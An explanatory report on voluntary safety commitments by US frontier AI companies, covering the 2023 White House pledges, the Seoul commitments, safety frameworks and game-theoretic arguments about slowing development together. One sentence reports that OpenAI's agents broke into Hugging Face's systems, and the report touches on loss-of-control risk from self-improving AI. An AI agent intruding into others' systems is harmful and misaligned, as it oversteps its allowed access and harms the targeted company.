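# Industry Bodies and Voluntary Commitments Among US AI Labs: What They Have Coordinated and Whether They Could Coordinate Pace

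## What AI companies can coordinate: practices and pace

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Five companies do most of the training of such models in the United States: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its lab Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which is owned by the rocket company SpaceX and has also used the name SpaceXAI since 2026. Since 2023 these companies have made voluntary commitments in varying combinations. These are public promises that no statute requires and no regulator directly enforces. The companies have signed pledges at the White House, founded an industry association and agreed to share information about threats. In 2026 some of their leaders began to publicly discuss slowing development together.

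Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly to give risk prevention time to keep up. One concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Worry about these risks spread after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

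### Why the companies compete on speed

Leads in this industry are short. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said in November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June, but its lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

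A short lead over competitors is worth a lot of money. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, citing the company's stock-market filing of October 2026, reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) noted in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic's own costs are much less flexible. According to Yeni Şafak, it has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, which is nearly thirteen years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. A company with such large commitments and so much revenue from new models needs to release its next model on time.

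Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, who said the company wanted investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI even as it admitted that safety might not keep up. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Other shareholders therefore cannot simply vote for more speed, but they have influence because the company needs more capital.

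The companies also hire from the same pool of researchers. Many of those researchers would presumably rather work at the front of the field than behind it, which gives companies a reason to move fast, but competition for talent can also reward responsible practices. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for.

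### Practices and pace

Companies coordinate on practices when they agree on how to test, secure, document or release their models. Each company can still build as fast as it likes. For example, it would be coordination on practices if all five agreed to run the same test before every release to check whether the model can help someone make biological weapons.

Companies coordinate on pace when they agree to limits on how fast they make their models more capable, or on when they train or release them. For example, five companies would be coordinating on pace if they agreed that none would start training its next model before March.

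Two episodes that Amodei recounted at the Council on Foreign Relations show how practices differ from pace. Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a chance to start the chatbot market itself but chose to release a little later, because it was unsure that it wanted to set off a race. Amodei thought the choice had "real commercial consequences". Later Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, the first of what the industry now calls safety frameworks, which name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each. He said the other companies had done the same within a few months. Amodei is not a neutral source, and Anthropic acted without any agreement in both episodes. Still, rivals copied the policy, whereas the delay left the chatbot market open to OpenAI.

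The reason is how much a company loses by taking each step alone. A company that runs the biological-weapons test while its rivals skip it loses some staff time and perhaps a few days, and it may become more attractive to customers or recruits. Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice had swayed their decision. He says those companies then tend to take an interest in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it doesn't require a formal agreement between companies.

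A delay has no such built-in reward, and how much a company loses by delaying depends on whether the others delay too. If all the companies wait six weeks, their order stays the same, but a company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks alone gives up nearly half of that lead. This is why Amodei could call Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

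Some safety practices also affect pace. A test that takes four months rather than an afternoon can delay a release. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors that do not adopt them. A safety framework may also include a promise to stop at some threshold, though this does not affect pace until a model reaches it.

Release dates are harder to classify. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer testing before release as pacing, because the company's internal capabilities keep growing during the tests. That is a fair point about safety, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. But delaying a release loses sales, just as delaying a training run does, so rivals have the same trouble agreeing to it. In studying agreements between competitors, it therefore makes sense to count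 both as pace and to identify which of the two slowed in each case.

Promoting good practices can also make it harder to slow the pace. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence over others' practices when it leads, and that being ahead accelerates the field. The commentator thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set an example induces others to race too, which is a poor trade if the example falls short of what safety requires.

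### The race as a payoff table

Game theory helps explain why delay is hard. In a simple model, two companies, A and B, each decide once whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 3, B 3. Both have time for safety work and neither loses ground. | A 1, B 4. B takes the lead and many of A's customers. |
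| A races | A 4, B 1. A takes the lead and many of B's customers. | A 2, B 2. Neither gains ground and both run more risk. |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, so A races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the numbers matters, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the same warning about a similar table.

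Notice that reassurance does nothing here. A could be completely certain that B will slow down, and it would still do better by racing.

The table assumes that both companies would prefer to go slowly together, which may not be true. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each earn 2 per round if both choose unsafe development and 1 if both choose safe development. Within a single round, both are better off racing, so the dilemma comes from risk that builds up over the whole race. Two safe players can expect a total of 59 each. Two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, which is less than 59 if the risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent. With these payoffs, companies that estimate a lower risk would have no common interest in slowing down.

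*Against racing to AGI* argues that people overestimate the prize for winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and raises the risk for everyone. If so, the table's 4 is too high for the company that races while its rival holds back.

### When each would slow if the other did

If that objection is right, a company that races ahead alone gains market share but also faces a larger chance of a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else. We can represent this by lowering its payoff from 4 to 2 and keeping the other payoffs the same.

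| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Now A does better by slowing if B slows (3 against 2) and by racing if B races (2 against 1). It is stable for both companies to slow and also for both to race, so they will slow down if they trust each other and race if they don't. Economists call this an assurance problem or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

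Whether A should slow depends on how likely B is to slow too. Let *p* be that probability. A's expected payoff from slowing is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, while racing gives it 2 whatever B does. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is worse than the table assumes, say 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises to two thirds. There are also more than two companies. If one company racing is enough to make the arrangement fail, and A is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals will slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds threshold.

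*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, and that trust between AI companies makes the cooperation problem less severe. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification matches the division between pace and practices, but nobody has measured the payoffs of actual companies.

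Which game the companies are in may depend on how dangerous the technology is to them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development between zero and full, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, which is the assurance problem again. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium.

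Firms can prefer to race even when the risk of disaster is substantial. When two firms are tied at the safety threshold, they prefer pacing together to racing together only if the effective yearly risk of disaster is at least as large as the extra yearly growth in profit from racing. If profits grow 10 percent a year when both race and 5 percent when both keep to the speed of safety work, the risk must reach roughly 5 percent a year before firms that care only about profit prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The model makes cooperation easier by assuming two firms that face the same known risk, whereas real executives disagree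 about how large the danger is.

People inside the companies often describe their position as an assurance problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The Decoder reported that the signatories included senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. According to Fortune (2026), such coordination would require a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

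Such statements are weaker evidence than they look. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint slowing to joint racing, so it too would call for a general slowdown, but it would then race. A leader has a further motive, since a general slowdown may protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his appeal. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* described Anthropic's earlier offer to slow if every rival did the same as a pledge that the company would never have to keep. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving up part of a lead or letting outsiders watch, are better evidence of which game a company thinks it is playing.

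### Four questions for every arrangement

The two tables suggest four questions about any promise the companies make: what they promised, who can see whether they keep it, what happens if they don't, and whether it affected their pace.

The wording of the promise comes first because a vague promise cannot be broken. A company that promises to develop AI responsibly can claim success almost regardless of what it does, but if it promises not to begin a training run before a certain date, starting early would clearly break the promise.

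Visibility matters because a company needs some basis for believing that a rival has slowed down. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside would know, since no outsider had seen the original date or would see the new one. Anthropic may well have done what it said, but a competitor deciding whether to wait as well would have only Anthropic's word for it.

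In the prisoner's dilemma table, a penalty of more than one point for any company that races makes slowing the better choice, whatever the rival does. The penalty might be a fine, the loss of customers or staff, or, where companies face the same choice repeatedly, a rival's decision to stop cooperating. It also has to be likely enough. If a two-point penalty lands half the time or less, racing is still at least as attractive as slowing.

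A company can keep every promise about testing and documentation and still accelerate, so its pace has to be assessed separately. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated, as ABC News reported, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had published the first safety framework, but it might have moved even faster without one. Any arrangement should therefore be judged by whether some training run or release came later than it otherwise would have.

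## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

### How the commitments came about

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on safeguards. The White House hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The administration also consulted twenty foreign governments. On July 21 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

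Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The administration was drafting an executive order at the time and hoped that Congress would legislate. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Of the five frontier companies, only xAI did not sign in any of the three rounds.

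The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) limits the commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so those five models were out of scope. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new model's release. If it means July 2023, the leading models released since then are in scope. If it means the release date, these commitments don't cover a new model that is only the second best in the world.

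The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. This presumably suited companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not competing to build the world's most capable model. The later signatories also had some extra latitude in testing, because they promised to test for each listed danger only where it was relevant to the model's capabilities and use, and in a manner consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

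### The eight commitments

First, companies commit to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They promise to give significant attention to weapons development, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. Outsiders can see whether a company claims to have run these tests, and external testers know what they did themselves, but no one outside the company can tell how thorough the internal tests were unless it publishes the details.

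Second, companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promise to join a forum for developing shared standards. The public can usually find out which companies belong to a forum, but often can't see what information they share there.

The third commitment is to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model. Companies promise to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, store the weights securely and run a program for detecting insider threats. Outsiders can see almost none of this, and a company that described its defenses in detail might help a thief.

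Fourth, companies promise to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses such as unsafe behavior, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has done this, since a bounty only works if researchers know about it.

The fifth commitment is to mark AI-generated audio and images, with a watermark or a record of their origin, and to provide tools that detect the mark. Anyone with a sample and the tool can check for the mark. The commitment does not cover text, or audio and images that people can readily distinguish from reality.

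Sixth, companies promise to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a report exists, but it is harder to judge whether it is complete, because companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if they think publication would be irresponsible.

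Seventh, companies promise to prioritize research on societal risks, and "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children. Outsiders can see the published research but can't tell whether it was a priority, because the companies didn't commit to a budget, staffing level or result.

Finally, companies agree to develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and to support the education of students, workers and citizens. Outsiders can see the resulting projects and courses, but can't tell whether the company would have run them without the commitment.

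The companies "intend" all eight commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The commitments have no end date, withdrawal procedure or schedule for reporting progress. It is unclear whether a state law would count, or whether a regulation covering only one commitment, such as watermarking, would release the companies from the other seven.

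None of the eight commitments limits the pace of AI development. They don't cap the computing power or size of a training run, set an earliest start date for training, or require a minimum interval between releases. The red-teaming commitment comes closest, since long tests can delay a release, but the companies set no minimum test length and named no result that would stop a release. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. Even if the report is accurate, testing for only a week doesn't clearly break the commitment.

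The reporting promise applies only to public releases, so a company can also train a more capable model and use it internally without having to report on it. If anything, the eighth commitment favors speed, because it is a promise to build and deploy frontier systems.

### The 2025 compliance study

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the signatories. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and scores 16 companies on all of them. The three indicators for the third commitment, for example, are whether a company secures its weights, has an insider threat program and limits access to relevant staff.

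Two researchers independently scored every item and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies had disclosed by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

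The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Scores varied just as widely between commitments. The table sets the average for each one beside how far an outsider could check it.

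| Commitment | Visible from outside? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Partly: claims and published results | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly: membership of forums | 53% |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Hardly at all | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | Yes | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | Yes | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Yes, though not its completeness | 64% |
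| 7. Research on societal risks | Partly: published work | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Partly: projects and courses | 35% |

The paper gives two averages for the third commitment, protecting model weights, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The abstract gives 17 percent, and the introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. The results section gives 22.9 percent, and the detailed score table credits Palantir with all three indicators. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference, since the average across the sixteen companies is 16.7 percent if Palantir scores zero. Protecting weights has the lowest average of any commitment with either figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and Meta met none.

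These numbers measure what companies disclosed, and a company can keep a promise without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. Adobe said that it red-teamed its image generator internally but got no point because it was unclear which risks the testers had covered. OpenAI got no point for an insider threat program, though it may well have had one that it didn't disclose.

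The objection that secrecy explains the low scores is strong for model weights, where secrecy is part of the protection, so a score of 17 or 23 percent is weak evidence of how safe the weights were. The objection is much weaker for bounties, because companies have strong reasons to advertise a bounty program, yet eight of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment. It also fails for public reporting, because a company breaks that commitment if it doesn't publish a report for a model in scope. If secrecy explained most of the low scores, the bounty score should have been well above the score for red-teaming, which is harder to see from outside, but the two are almost the same.

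The method can also inflate companies' scores. Eight of them made no audio or image models and received full credit for marking such content, which helps explain the 92 percent. Anthropic was one of the eight, and without those four automatic points it would have met 20 of 26 indicators, or about 77 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

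Bounties are another example. OpenAI and Microsoft received full marks for them, but a few months earlier Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, had told Transformer that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models and that Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The programs may have changed in between, but a yes-or-no score can easily miss this kind of gap. Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than the 53.3 percent average.

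### Did the pledge change what companies did?

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed a company's behavior. The companies may already have been following most of the guidelines when they signed, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news summary of the July announcement.

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed the pledge, and scored them once, so their study can't estimate the pledge's effect. That would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed and how similar companies that never signed behaved afterward. Among the signatories, the July 2023 group averaged 69.0 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. Two extra months can't explain much of that gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cutoff. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

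The same problem affects their finding about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four of the signatories founded days after the July announcement. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Membership might have improved their practices, but all six are also large developers with plenty of staff to run tests and write them up, so they might have scored just as well without the forum.

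Some of the individual indicators suggest that commercial incentives explain much of what the companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, although all had promised to do so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. Those agreements are among the more likely effects of the commitments, because the companies had promised to work toward such sharing and had a less obvious commercial reason to do it. But they may have wanted government testing for their own reasons.

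The pledge led companies to publish documents they would probably not have written otherwise. Anthropic published a web page that matches each of its public commitments to the steps it has taken, and seven other signatories released material about how they were meeting theirs. These documents are not always reliable. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues did not accept this as sharing beyond public disclosure.

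MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress after one year, and six replied. Benton Institute's summary of the results, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, reports that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but that it was unclear what the commitments had changed. The commitments may also have discouraged companies from cutting back on testing. A company that already tests its models gives up little by promising to continue, but the promise may make it harder to stop when the tests become expensive or a rival is about to release. Neither this review nor the later study could detect that benefit, because a survey of current practice can't identify cuts that were avoided.

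The evidence that the pledge influenced government is stronger than the evidence that it changed what companies do. The White House said that Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments, and an Amazon executive quoted by Transformer called them a foundation for work with policymakers in several countries.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish, six months after signing, a report on what they did for each commitment. The report would be more useful if it also described what the company was already doing when it signed.

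### What remained after January 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order after returning to office in January 2025, but he did not undo the commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. The companies had made the promises themselves, and the terms keep them in effect until regulation replaces them. OpenAI had also published the text on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so at least one signatory's promise was on record outside government websites.

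The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. When it left office, no other body existed to do so. In September 2026, Trump obtained a separate voluntary accord from leading AI companies, which he described as "morally" binding.

Breaking a voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and the states have similar powers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law-firm article published four days after the July announcement, argued that these powers cover the commitments. Senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed the commitments, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely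 claimed to follow voluntary programs, including two programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defense.

The argument is sound, but it works better for some commitments than for others. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) sets out the test for deception: a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means that it would matter to the consumer's choice. If a company promised to test for dangerous capabilities, advertised its model as safe and never ran the tests, the FTC would have a plausible case. It would be much harder to show that consumers chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to detect insider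 threats, or that a company which promised to "work toward" sharing information had done too little.

The International Center for Law & Economics relied on the same requirement when it argued that the FTC may lack a viable case against AI companies over how they steer their models' answers. That dispute concerned a proposed FTC policy on steering, not safety pledges. With the 2023 commitments, the FTC could at least point to an explicit promise.

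The agency also has to want to bring the case. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes how the FTC's approach under Trump has included a review of its past orders to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency's interest in safety claims grew after the security incidents of 2026. In September, a senior official confirmed a broad probe into alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. An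 agency would need both to compare a company's public claims with its conduct.

Eight states went further on October 14, 2026, suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws and alleging that it had misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. They are seeking civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states still have to prove their allegations. Neither Mint's account of the lawsuits nor Engadget's account of the subpoenas mentions the 2023 commitments, so the theory that a company could be liable for breaking them still appears untested.

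Even a successful case would have a limited effect, because deception law penalizes a company for telling consumers one thing and doing another. A company can comply by keeping its promise, but also by announcing that it no longer makes the promise or by wording the next one more loosely.

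## The Seoul commitments and the promise to halt dangerous models

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The British and South Korean governments announced these promises as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the earlier White House commitments, no company had named a test result that would stop it from building or releasing a model. Of the voluntary texts that the US frontier companies signed before 2026, the Seoul commitments came closest to limiting pace.

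### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. All five US frontier companies signed, including xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

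Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also has to explain which safeguards will keep the risk below each threshold and what the company will do if they fall short. The company may continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

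The Seoul promise bears on pace because it includes the word "develop." It might require a company to stop training, whereas the White House reporting commitment covered only public releases. But the Seoul text doesn't limit how fast a company can develop models if its safeguards keep up with them.

The companies choose their own thresholds. They should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they decided. They also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. No one is assigned to inspect them, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

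The text contains no exception for competition. On a plain reading, a company can't cross its own threshold just because a rival already has. But two passages give companies some flexibility. A note allows them to consider "other relevant risk factors" when they define thresholds, which could include what rivals have released. Companies may also change their approach over time if they publicly explain why.

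### From threshold to safeguard to halt

Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, shows how the steps were supposed to work. A model would reach one threshold if it could significantly help people who had basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested for this using versions of its models without safety training, since an attacker might get around that training or steal the model.

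If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to apply the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If these weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

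Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025 and reported that they were feasible at a reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). The safeguards were ready, so the threshold did not force a halt. The promise may still have given the company a strong reason to finish them, because it could not launch the model without them. Anthropic credits the policy with leading it to develop better filters for dangerous content. If that is right, the promise sped up the company's safety work without delaying its models.

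The company itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgment has become harder. Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

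Outsiders also rely on the company to report its own lapses. After the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the lapses to pose minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed testing. The longer deadline may well be better, but the change also shows that a company can extend its own deadline after missing it.

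Outsiders could verify a halt in training more easily if they knew the company's plans in advance. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies could tell the public or trusted partners when they expect a training run to begin and end, how much computing power it will use, and whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold. An evaluator with that information could ask why a company continued a run it expected to cross a threshold.

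### Which companies published frameworks, and how alike they are

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, including all five US frontier companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of these six are Chinese developers, which matters because US companies often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. The remaining two signatories were IBM, which had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

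METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Even these counts are generous, because METR credits Nvidia with a condition for halting development when Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary.

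The table compares how the five US frontier companies handled biological weapons at that time.

| Company | Threshold | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. | Withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models. |
| OpenAI | "High": the model helps novices create known threats. "Critical": it helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones. | At High, don't deploy. At Critical, halt development. |
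| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm at a severe scale. | Continue only once the company judges the risk acceptable. |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. | Stop development. |
| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. | Don't deploy. METR found no condition for halting development. |

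These frameworks have the same basic design, but the companies might not stop at the same point. xAI's threshold is the easiest to measure, but it tests whether the model refuses dangerous questions rather than whether it could answer them, so xAI can meet it by training the model to refuse more often. The other four companies assess how much help a model could give, which is closer to the actual danger but leaves more room for judgment.

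They also measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, so the comparison doesn't change when rivals release better models. Meta asks what its model would uniquely enable. If a rival's model can already help with the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing new and has not reached the threshold.

Who makes the final decision matters as much as the threshold. At OpenAI, a safety committee can find the safeguards inadequate, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It concluded that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because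 they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

Some governments now require such frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law gives a written promise more force, but each company still writes its own framework. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to address the law's requirements, so breaking its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not clearly break the law.

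### How the halt came to depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that such a release had happened and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

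Google DeepMind similarly noted in its 2025 framework that some safeguards do much less good unless all the relevant companies use them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. METR's excerpts show that Google DeepMind may also treat its protection of a model's weights as adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. If every company protected its weights poorly, they could all pass this test.

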